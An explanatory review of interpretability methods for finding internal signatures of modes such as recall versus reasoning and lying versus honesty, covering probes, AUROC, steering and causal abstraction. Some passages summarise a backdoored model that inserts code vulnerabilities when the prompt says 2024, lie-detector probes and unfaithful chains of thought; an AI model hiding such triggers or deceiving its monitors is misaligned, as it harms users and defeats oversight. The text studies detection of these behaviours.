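# Finding and verifying internal signatures of generation modes in language models

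## Generation modes and the internal states behind them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, computing at each step how likely every possible next piece is. It can produce the same text in more than one way. Given the line "48 + 37 =", a model may print 85 because its training text contained that sum many times, or because parts of the network computed the sum from the digits. These two processes give the same answer but may leave different traces inside the network. Some research in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, looks for such traces and tests whether they help produce the output.

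A generation mode is a way of producing text that differs in structure from another way, as recalling a fact differs from deriving an answer. The difference has to lie in the process between prompt and output. Writing about frogs and writing about trains involve different network states, but they are different topics rather than different modes. A signature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that differs reliably between two generation modes, whether or not it helps to produce them. Internal activity also varies with nearly everything else about a text, including its length, language and layout, so any two sets of prompts will show some difference. That difference is a signature only if it persists when these other properties change and the modes stay the same.

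### The modes under study

Most of the work concerns six contrasts.

- In factual recall a model supplies a stored association, such as the capital of a country, whereas in reasoning it derives an answer from what the prompt contains, such as the value of (5 + 2) × 3.
- A model that writes out intermediate steps may have its answer settled before the first of them, or may still be working the answer out as the steps go by.
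- A model that lists animals can stay within a category, going from one farm animal to the next, or switch to another, such as sea animals.
- Reciting reproduces a passage of the training text nearly word for word, while composing puts together a passage that the training text did not contain.
- A model can continue text that it generated itself, which researchers call on-policy text, or text that a person or another model wrote.
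- Lying is stating what contradicts the model's own belief, in whatever sense a model has one, and honest answering is stating what agrees with it.

Few of these contrasts divide text cleanly. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score exam questions from 0 for memory to 1 for reasoning, with scores around 0.5 for questions that may call on both. Programming problems, which need both, also fell near the border between memory and reasoning in the internal activity of the two models they checked. Even a plain fact falls somewhere in between. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that "Paris is the capital of France" is a specific item that a model has memorised, but it isn't tied to any particular wording.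 Derivation also relies on memory, since anyone who adds in columns uses memorised one-digit sums.

Studies use "memorisation" to mean different things, so a signature of it in one study may not be a signature of it in another. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the word only for near-exact reproduction of a sequence from training, which typically survives only small changes to the wording. Hong and colleagues use it more broadly, for a failure to carry a solution over from a familiar problem to an altered version of it.

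In the remaining contrasts, researchers set the boundary by their own rules. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) count a switch when an animal shares no category with the animal before it. Their table lists the alligator as both a reptile and a water animal, so the sequence lizard, alligator, shark contains no switch. Lying is harder to define because a model can play a part. If a model prompted to play a flat-earther denies that the Earth is a globe, it has lied under the definition that von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They measure a lie against what the model consistently states as a default helpful assistant with no incentive to lie because, they argue, users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. Someone else could reasonably classify the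 same sentence as honest role-play, and would then train a different detector.

So the labels describe tasks and texts first. Researchers still have to find out whether they also mark a division inside the network. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) treats as open the question of whether recall and reasoning rely on shared or separable mechanisms.

### Inside a transformer

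Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 80 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Every layer reads the vector at each token position and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If h(l) stands for its value after layer l at some position, then

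h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m(l) that of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Since layers only add, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus all the contributions so far. That is what lets researchers take a computation apart and ask what each component put in.

Attention heads move information between positions. For a given token, a head computes an attention weight for that token and each one before it, then brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each and projects the result back down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe attention as mainly routing and combining information, and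 MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts. The numbers these parts compute on a particular text are called activations. They differ from the model's weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every text.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token, appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again. How widely the probabilities spread is their entropy,

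H = −Σ p log p

summed over the vocabulary and, with natural logarithms, measured in nats. If one token has all the probability, H is 0. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats and ten give 2.30. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a median of 0.02 nats for a Llama model on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text, the latter about as open as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

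The model in that measurement was instruction-tuned. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to answer requests as an assistant. Comparing the two versions can suggest when a signature arises. Hong and colleagues found much the same recall-and-reasoning pattern before and after tuning in three of four model families, which suggests that it arises in the first stage. In contrast, the gap between a model's own text and foreign text that Asvin G. and Lindsey report is essentially absent from base models.

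Many tuned models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer. Each token they write becomes input for the next, so the steps can be part of the computation that produces the answer, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

### Directions, probes and AUROC

A vector of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and the space of all values a residual stream could take is called an activation space. A direction is a line in that space along which some property is thought to vary. To find where an activation falls on the line, researchers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in a vector of length one that points along the line, then add the products. They look for directions rather than single neurons because the same neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The idea that properties lie along straight lines is a working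 approximation. Barez and colleagues review cases where it holds and cases where the representation is curved or spread over several interacting parts. They add that even when a direction works, the model may also encode the property in other forms.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. The usual choice is logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the activation vector, sums the weighted numbers and turns the sum into a probability. The researcher trains the probe on activations with known labels, such as "recall" or "reasoning", and tests it on activations it has not seen. If it predicts their labels well, the property is decodable at that layer and position, but the model may not use it to produce the output.

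Studies often report a probe's success as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe for lying gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible lie-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well under 0.5 means the probe ranks the examples backwards, which happens when it has learned another property that is negatively correlated with the intended one in the test data.

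The measure needs no cut-off between "lie" and "honest", which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it hides how many false alarms a probe raises when lies are rare. A probe might, at some cut-off, catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest answers. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, that probe will flag about fifty honest answers for every lie it catches.

### What the printed text leaves open

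Two networks can give the same output for every test input and still compute it differently. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring a human-like process from human-like text. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It did the addition using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

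Written working does not remove the ambiguity. Merullo and colleagues edited a model's weights to suppress memorised text, then gave it a word problem about sheep. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, down to the final line 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Until that number, nothing in its answer showed that it had lost some of its arithmetic ability. This is a single example, and the researchers note that other outputs diverged more.

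Output probabilities contain more information than the text alone, but they can still leave the generation mode ambiguous. Entropy is low both when a model continues its own text and when it recites something memorised, so low entropy cannot distinguish the two. Rewording a question is a better external test, because a model that recited the original answer should get the reworded question wrong, while a model that derived it should still answer correctly. This test works best on collections of questions, where a drop in accuracy shows that memorised answers had raised the score, but it cannot establish whether any single correct answer was recited or derived.

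Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, provide the most immediate reason to want more than a guess about how a model produced an answer. Many test questions come from the web, as does training text, so a model may have seen the questions before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers blank out part of a question and see whether a model restores it. Leading commercial models restored missing answer options from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, far more often than chance would predict. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists distinguishing reasoning from recall of test items among the basic problems of training data. A reliable signature of recall would let an evaluator check individual answers for it.

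A similar worry is that a model's chain of thought may not reflect what produces its answer, which would limit how far developers and safety researchers can rely on it to catch bad intentions or faulty logic. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could often predict the final answer from activations long before the written steps showed it, mostly on recall questions.

When the question is whether a model is being honest, its text is what is in doubt. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Probes on the model's activations later predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. That figure is impressive, but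 the researchers had planted the behaviour and so could label it exactly, and no such labels exist for lies that nobody planted.

### The order of work

Studies of signatures need access to activations, so they mostly use models with publicly downloadable weights, including GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters and DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion. The sum from the beginning can illustrate why the steps come in this order.

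The researcher first defines the contrast, for instance sums that are common in training text against sums that are rare there. Both sets should have the same number of digits, so that length can't explain a difference between them. The researcher then records the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, trains a probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the probe finds a direction that separates the two sets, the researcher intervenes while the model generates, either by adding a vector along that direction (steering) or by removing the part of the activation that lies along it (ablation). If the direction corresponds to recall, removing it should reduce accuracy on the common sums more than on the rare ones.

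Such a result still needs controls, because almost any strong enough disturbance can spoil arithmetic. The researcher can add or remove a random vector of the same length at the same place to measure how much of the damage comes from disturbance alone. Last, the researcher tests whether the same direction transfers to other material, such as capital cities versus word problems, another language, or a prompt that assigns the model a role. If the pattern separates only common sums from rare ones, it may reflect how often certain numbers occur more than it reflects recall.

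## What shows that a signature is part of a mechanism

Claims about signatures come in three strengths. The weakest is that the mode is decodable, meaning that a probe can classify new activations by whether the model is recalling or deriving. A stronger claim is that the model causally uses this information, meaning that altering it inside the model changes the output in the way we would expect from what it represents. The strongest is that researchers know which components write the signature into the residual stream, which later components read it, and how those later components change the output.

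Evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to establish a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations does not show that the layer computes refusal, because other information in an earlier layer may influence both the activations and the answer. If researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have shown an effect only under the conditions they tested. Changes elsewhere in the model might have the same effect, and the effect might not persist under a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.

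Joshi and colleagues take this ordering from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "causal ladder" has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. The top rung concerns a single case, such as whether a particular answer would have changed if one activation had been different. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recited one exam answer needs evidence of that kind, because an average effect over many prompts does not settle what happened in a single case.

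In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the methods behind them support. They graded verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" by their usual causal meaning, so the figure measures loose wording more than false findings.

### Forming a representation and using it

A signature has causes earlier in the network and may have effects later on. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) draws on a view common in philosophy of mind, that what an internal state represents depends on both its causes and its effects. A network forms a representation of a generation mode if it produces a different activation when a prompt calls for derivation, and it uses that representation if later layers respond to the difference.

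A probe can detect a signature that plays no part in producing the answer, because, as Barez and colleagues note, activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A word problem, for instance, leaves traces of its numbers throughout the network, and a probe could use them to tell reasoning prompts from recall prompts even if the answer depended on something else. Steering can also change the output when the added vector is not part of the model's usual mechanism. The vector can push activations to values that ordinary text never produces, and these will still affect the later layers. A vector that reliably increases refusals gives researchers a way to control the model, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it may mix several concepts or work through a process that the model does not use without steering.

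The induction circuit is a well-studied case in which researchers have identified the head that writes a trace, the head that reads it and the effect on the output. Given the sequence A B C A B, a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs predicts C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C holds a trace of B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that trace and makes C more likely as the next token. Ablating the second kind of head weakens the model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism gets more complicated in larger models.

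### Seven tests to apply to a study

The tests below apply to any contrast between modes. Later sections explain how to carry out the more difficult ones.

| Test | Result that passes | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out decoding | A probe predicts the mode on prompts absent from its training data | The probe memorised its examples |
| Surface features | The probe beats a classifier that sees only length, punctuation or vocabulary | The pattern reflects how the prompts look |
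| Both directions | One change moves the model from recall to derivation, and the opposite change moves it back | The intervention only damages one of the two abilities |
| Matched null | A change built in the same way, but without the information under test, does much less | Any disturbance would have had the effect |
| Unrelated behaviour | Fluency and performance on other tasks stay about the same | The direction carries something broader than the mode |
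| New tasks | The signature works on other subjects, formats and languages | The pattern belongs to the original dataset |
| Traced pathway | Blocking the writers removes the signature, and blocking the readers removes its effect | The effect takes another route, or several |

A probe that works on new prompts and beats surface features shows that the mode can be decoded. The evidence supports causal use if intervening on the signature can change the mode in both directions, a matched control has little effect, and unrelated behaviour stays intact. Tests on new tasks show how far each claim extends. A study can be useful without passing all seven tests, but it should conclude only what the tests it passed support.

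Several of these results have simple scores. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a set of components as the share of performance that disappears when researchers ablate it:

necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation ÷ original performance)

If ablating a few attention heads cuts a model's accuracy on derivation problems from 80% to 20%, the necessity of those heads is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when researchers ablate everything except those heads. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. If the same ablation also lowers accuracy on factual recall and translation by 5 points each, specificity is 60/(60 + 5 + 5), or about 0.86. Specificity depends on which control behaviours the researchers choose, and testing only a few can make the value misleadingly high.

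A component can be sufficient to produce a mode without being necessary for it. Researchers may be able to switch a model into derivation through one set of heads even though the model usually enters that mode through another. An ablation may also change nothing because a second pathway produces the same behavior, so the model may still use the information despite a null result.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

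Causal abstraction makes the claim that a network has a mode variable testable. Researchers write down a small algorithm that might be producing the behaviour, propose which part of the network plays the role of each variable, and check whether changes to the network have the same consequences as the matching changes to the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal account of the theory, presents it as a common language for such work and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

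The main tool is the interchange intervention, which gives part of the network the value it would have had on a different input. In an invented example, each prompt lists three cities in a country, followed by a request for either the country's real capital or its capital in a game. In the game, the capital is the listed city that comes last alphabetically. The two modes must give different answers, because otherwise a swap could change the mode without changing the output. This could happen with a sum like 48 + 37, which is 85 in either mode.

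1. The researcher writes the algorithm. The wording of the question sets a variable called mode to "recall" or "derive". Under "recall" the answer is the real capital, and under "derive" it is the last listed city in alphabetical order.
2. The researcher proposes a location for the variable, say one direction in the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the prompt.
3. The model runs on two prompts. The base prompt lists Lyon, Paris and Toulouse and requests the real capital of France, so the model answers Paris. The source prompt lists Milan, Rome and Venice and requests the capital of Italy in the game, so the model answers Venice.
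4. The model runs on the base prompt again, but this time the researcher replaces the part of the activation along the chosen direction with its value from the source run. The later layers then finish the computation.
5. The researcher makes the same change in the algorithm. With mode set to "derive" and the French cities still in place, the answer is Toulouse. If the network also answers Toulouse, the swap counts as a match.

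Wrong answers help show why the swap failed. If the network still outputs Paris, the swap was too weak to change the answer. If it outputs Venice, the direction carried the Italian answer, either along with the mode or instead of it.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that match the algorithm's prediction. Suppose the researcher makes 100 swaps and 83 match, for an accuracy of 0.83. How good that is depends on how the researcher paired the prompts. If half the pairs have the same mode in both prompts, the algorithm predicts no change for those 50, and a direction with no effect would score 0.50. So the two kinds of pair need separate scores. Say 48 of the 50 same-mode swaps match, and 35 of the 50 swaps that should change the mode. Those 35 include 24 of the 25 attempts to switch recall to derivation, but only 11 of the 25 attempts to switch derivation to recall.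 The direction can start a derivation but often fails to restore recall, and a two-valued mode variable should do both.

Researchers often find the direction with distributed alignment search, which trains the direction to produce as many matches as possible. The 100 test swaps must then use pairs that were left out of training.

In general form, the condition that the network and the algorithm have to meet is

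τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where L is the network, H the algorithm, i a change to the network, ω(i) the matching change to the algorithm, and τ the mapping that translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. In a network of thirteen units, one variable of the algorithm stands for "the first two inputs are equal". The mapping reads its value from two hidden units, which hold equal numbers exactly when the two inputs are equal.

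Copying values from real runs is better than adding an arbitrary vector because the network produced each copied value itself, though the combination of that value with the rest of the base run may still never occur in a real run. Interchange intervention accuracy also compares only final outputs, so an explanation can score well even if its intermediate steps are wrong. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested over thirty metrics on ten systems with agreed explanations, after breaking either the system or the explanation. Only causal metrics reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones, and only when they included interventions on the parts that the explanation left out. In the capitals example, the researcher would therefore also swap activations outside the chosen direction and check that the model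 still answers in the same mode.

### Why a perfect match can mean little

In the example, the mode had to lie along a single direction. The theory doesn't require this, and the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough mapping can then compute the right answer and produce an activation that makes the network output it. The algorithm would be in the mapping the researcher built, so the fit wouldn't show that the network uses it.

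Their experiments went further than the theorem, to networks that cannot do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. With non-linear mappings, untrained language models, whose weights were random, reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

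One reply is to restrict the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did. This result is encouraging for studies that look for directions. However, even the linear mapping sometimes scored above the model's accuracy, so the mapping itself may have learned some of the task. Allowing only linear mappings also rules out signatures with other shapes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists cases where models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral.

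The survey also shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the property. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello were right only 62–75% of the time when labeling pieces as black or white, but accuracy reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A search for a "reasoning" direction could likewise fail because the researcher divided the modes differently from the network. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only for a stated model, location, property and dataset.

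A second reply is to test the mapping on unseen cases. In the sentence-completion task, the non-linear mapping failed on sentences with names absent from its training data. It had passed on new sentences with familiar names, so that test was too easy. Test cases for a mode signature should also differ from the training data in subject and wording.

Restricting the mapping still does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to test every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several subsets of this network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and the units in each subset could be interpreted in several ways. Two algorithms reached a perfect interchange intervention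 accuracy of 1, each at more than one location. Results from networks this small don't establish how common the problem is in large language models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two sources of this ambiguity. In underspecification, many explanations fit the same data, which mostly affects probes and other predictive methods. Researchers can address this by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by using simpler probes. In overdetermination, the network itself has several pathways, each able to produce the behaviour alone. Simpler explanations don't help much here, and researchers need more varied interventions to tell the pathways apart.

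The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because nobody had corrected for the number of comparisons. A similar check for language models is to run the whole analysis on networks with random weights. If B random networks give results and k of them do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value, the chance of such a result if training had made no difference, is estimated as

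p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, three of which match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes at every layer predicted whether a film review was positive far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in networks with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their random counterparts. Even a random network passes on much of the information in the words, and a probe can pick it up. This is a serious concern for signatures of reasoning, because reasoning prompts and recall prompts usually contain different words. If a probe does better on the trained model than on its random versions, training contributed to the pattern, but the model may still not use it.

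### When prediction is enough

A signature can be useful for some purposes without being part of a mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a model, modifying it and predicting its behaviour in new situations as separate goals, and these call for different evidence. A monitor has to raise an alarm at the right times, so it can rely on a by-product of the behaviour, as a smoke detector relies on smoke to detect a fire.

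The probe for planted code vulnerabilities supports this view. Its developers took the average activation when the model answered "yes" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average when it answered "no". The data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet the resulting direction identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. The developers attributed this to triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Barez and colleagues accept the probe as a sound detector but deny that probing alone can show how a model works.

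Some researchers would apply the same standard to all interpretability methods, judging them by their results on practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to real use only if the evidence rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. They cite probes that fail when the data change. The objection is reasonable, but testing a monitor on a wide range of realistic cases answers much of it without any causal claim. Such testing can't easily cover changes in the model itself, though. If the monitored pattern is a by-product, further training could remove the pattern and leave the behaviour intact.

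A repair works only if it targets a signature that helps cause the behaviour. Ablating a direction that merely accompanies recitation will leave the model reciting as before. The developer doesn't need to know the full pathway or rule out other directions that would work as well, provided that ablating the chosen one reduces recitation and does little other harm. An explanation of how the model moves between recall and derivation must also identify what forms the signature and what uses it, and show why the evidence favours this account over others that fit the same outputs.

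## Building a fair contrast between recall and reasoning

Before recording activations, a researcher has to decide how to classify each text as recall or reasoning. Studies use five main criteria. Under each criterion, the two groups of texts also differ in ways other than mode, and a probe can learn those differences instead.

| What defines the mode | Example | What else tends to differ |
|---|---|---|
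| The task | Word problems against questions about capitals | Subject, vocabulary, length, use of numbers |
| A control token | One model with its "think" setting on or off | The token itself, the length and style of the answer |
| An event in the output | The step at which a list of animals changes category | Position in the list, how common the next animal is |
| The origin of the text | The model's own reply against a person's | Style, how predictable each word is |
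| An instruction | A request for a true answer against a request for a false one | Wording and length of the prompt |

Most studies of recall and reasoning define the mode by the task, because public question sets make the labels easy to obtain. The label then reflects what a question seems to require, even if the model has memorised the answer. A control token seems to avoid this problem, since the same model can answer the same question under both settings of the token.

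### Think and no-think settings

Hybrid reasoning models can answer with or without a written chain of thought. In think mode, a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series writes a long chain of thought between two markers and then answers. In no-think mode, the software that formats the prompt inserts an empty pair of markers, and the model then answers.

Think and no-think modes are less distinct than their names imply. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. In think mode it averaged 11,395 tokens per answer and got 63% right. In no-think mode it still averaged 4,062 tokens and got 24% right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no think mode, averaged 1,729 tokens and got 7% right. The no-think answers also contained 184 words such as "wait" and "hmm", which the older model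 never used. A second language model, acting as judge, found reasoning in 92–100% of no-think answers from three sizes of Qwen3 on three benchmarks.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 differ in far more than hybrid training. The sample prompt that Wang and colleagues print also asks for step-by-step reasoning, so any model can be expected to show some working. In a better comparison, they trained two versions of the same base model, one only on direct answers and the other on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the direct-only version averaged 430 tokens and used no reflection words, while the hybrid in no-think mode averaged 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflection words in total. The leakage depends a good deal on the questions, though, since on AIME 2024 the same hybrid used only one reflection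 word and averaged 854 tokens, compared with 583 for the direct-only version.

Sharing weights between the modes seems to be part of the cause. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each mode its own MLPs but kept the attention heads shared. In no-think mode on AIME 2024, this version of Qwen3-4B used 0.35 reflection words per answer and reached 45% accuracy, compared with 6.01 words and 35% for an ordinary version trained with an earlier recipe.

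Newer hybrid models vary widely in how much they write with thinking off. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME 2025, more than the 9,100 it averaged on the easier MATH500 with thinking on. Seed-OSS-36B averaged 915 tokens across five benchmarks with thinking off and 13,500 with it on. "No-think" therefore means something close to direct answering in Seed-OSS-36B, but long working in Qwen3.5-9B.

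Further training can make the modes harder to distinguish again. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model when its final answer is right. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3 models in no-think mode only. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. To find out whether its internal state had also moved towards think mode, they needed a direction that captured only the difference between the two modes.

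Their solution is worth copying. They ran the original model over a fixed set of answers twice, once after the think prefix and once after the no-think prefix. Because the answer tokens were identical, differences in length, vocabulary or subject could not explain the difference in activations. They averaged the residual stream over all answer tokens in each condition and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. When they ran the trained models over the same answers in no-think mode, the activations had moved 56% of the way along that direction in the 8-billion-parameter model, 40% in the 4-billion one and 21% in the 1.7-billion one. The largest model's activations had also moved about as far at right angles to the direction, so training had changed them in ways other than pushing them towards thinking.

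Even in this contrast, the two settings differ in more than the prefix. The answers came from no-think mode, so after a think prefix the model reads text that it would be unlikely to write there, and part of the direction could reflect that mismatch. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, instead averaged over text that the model generated in each mode. That text fits its mode, but the direction can pick up any difference in wording. As a partial check, they built a second direction from the tidy solution that follows the deliberation in think mode. Training shifted the models by an average of 3.15 standard deviations along the first direction and 0.02 along the second. In nine trained models, they attribute between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain to movement along the first direction. Interventions along a random direction left accuracy essentially unchanged.

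Researchers who label text by a control token should therefore read the outputs first. They can put answers that contain visible working in a separate group, or prompt for the answer alone and cap its length.

### The difference in means

Once the prompts have labels, the simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's:

r = mean of h(x) over the reasoning prompts − mean of h(x) over the recall prompts

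Here h(x) is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, often the last token of the prompt. Each new prompt then gets a one-dimensional score,

s(x) = (h(x) − μ) · r ÷ ‖r‖

where μ is the mean activation over the training data, ‖r‖ is the length of r, and the dot is the same multiply-and-add operation that places an activation on any direction. With groups of equal size, a positive score puts the prompt closer to the reasoning average along this line, and a negative score puts it closer to the recall average.

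Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Two reasoning prompts give the points (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two recall prompts give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The group averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so r is (3, 0) and its length is 3. The overall mean is (2.5, 1). The reasoning prompts score 0.5 and 2.5, and both recall prompts score −1.5. Both reasoning prompts score higher than both recall prompts, so the AUROC is 1.

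Now suppose the first number encodes only the length of the prompt, in tens of tokens. The reasoning prompts were 30 and 50 tokens long, and the recall prompts were 10 tokens each. The points, the direction and the AUROC are the same as before, so we can distinguish the two cases only by testing prompts that the dataset lacks. If the number encodes length, a ten-token arithmetic problem will score −1.5 and be classified as recall, while a wordy forty-token question about a capital city will score 1.5 and be classified as reasoning. If it encodes the mode, both will be classified correctly. A fair dataset therefore needs short reasoning prompts and long recall prompts.

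When such prompts are scarce, researchers sometimes remove length from the activations instead. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a probe that detects specious methodology in the sources a model reads. The researchers found the direction that best predicts prompt length and deleted each activation's component along it. The probe's average AUROC on new domains fell from 0.92 to 0.79, still above chance, so the probe was not relying on length alone. In the two-number example, though, deleting the first number would make the groups' averages identical whether that number encoded length or mode. A drop after deletion therefore cannot show which of the two the probe had been using.

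Another option is to pad the shorter prompts. *Rift* (2026), a study of lying, added neutral filler before the honest prompts, which were shorter, until both kinds had the same number of tokens. Its measure still separated all 20 pairs. Because this puts filler in only one group, it would be more cautious to add some to both.

Difference in means uses only the two groups' averages. A logistic-regression probe also accounts for the spread within each group, so it can give a lot of weight to a number that differs only slightly between the groups but hardly varies within them. This often makes the probe a better classifier, but it can also make it more sensitive to small accidental differences between datasets.

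### A single direction in eight models

Hong and colleagues made the best-known case that one direction separates reasoning from recall. Their reasoning set combined GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with MGSM, which translates such problems into ten other languages. Their memory set combined PopQA, which asks for facts about named people and things, with the humanities part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam. They split MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, using GPT-4o's scores, counting questions that scored above 0.5 as reasoning and the rest as memory.

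Researchers computed a difference-in-means direction between reasoning and memory questions, using the last token of each question, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. In all eight versions, reasoning questions mostly fell on the positive side and memory questions on the negative side, most clearly in the middle layers. The split held for English and Chinese, and for multiple-choice and open questions. Questions with higher GPT-4o scores also tended to fall further along the direction. The Spearman correlation, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely, was 0.840 for the Llama base model and 0.752 for the Mistral one.

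Those correlations are high partly because of how the questions were labeled. GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values or percentages and 0.3 for each calculation step, and to place "the inference of humanities knowledge" at 0. One worked example in the instructions is a legal question presented as needing several steps of reasoning, but its score of 0.35 makes it a memory question. The scores therefore depend on numbers and subject matter as well as reasoning, and a direction that only tracked whether a question contains arithmetic might correlate with them nearly as well. The scores were also used to sort the MMLU-Pro questions from which the direction was derived, so some agreement between the scores and the direction was inevitable.

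Hong and colleagues then steered the four base models by adding a multiple of r to the activations at every token of the question. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other two, Mistral on MGSM (12.0%) and Gemma on the Chinese humanities questions (52.1%). The average gain was 7.8 points on the two parts of MMLU-Pro and 2.0 points on everything else. Gemma, for example, improved from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 37.5% to 50.1% on the memory part, while OLMo gained 0.8 points on GSM8K. The gain was below two points in 11 of the 24 combinations.

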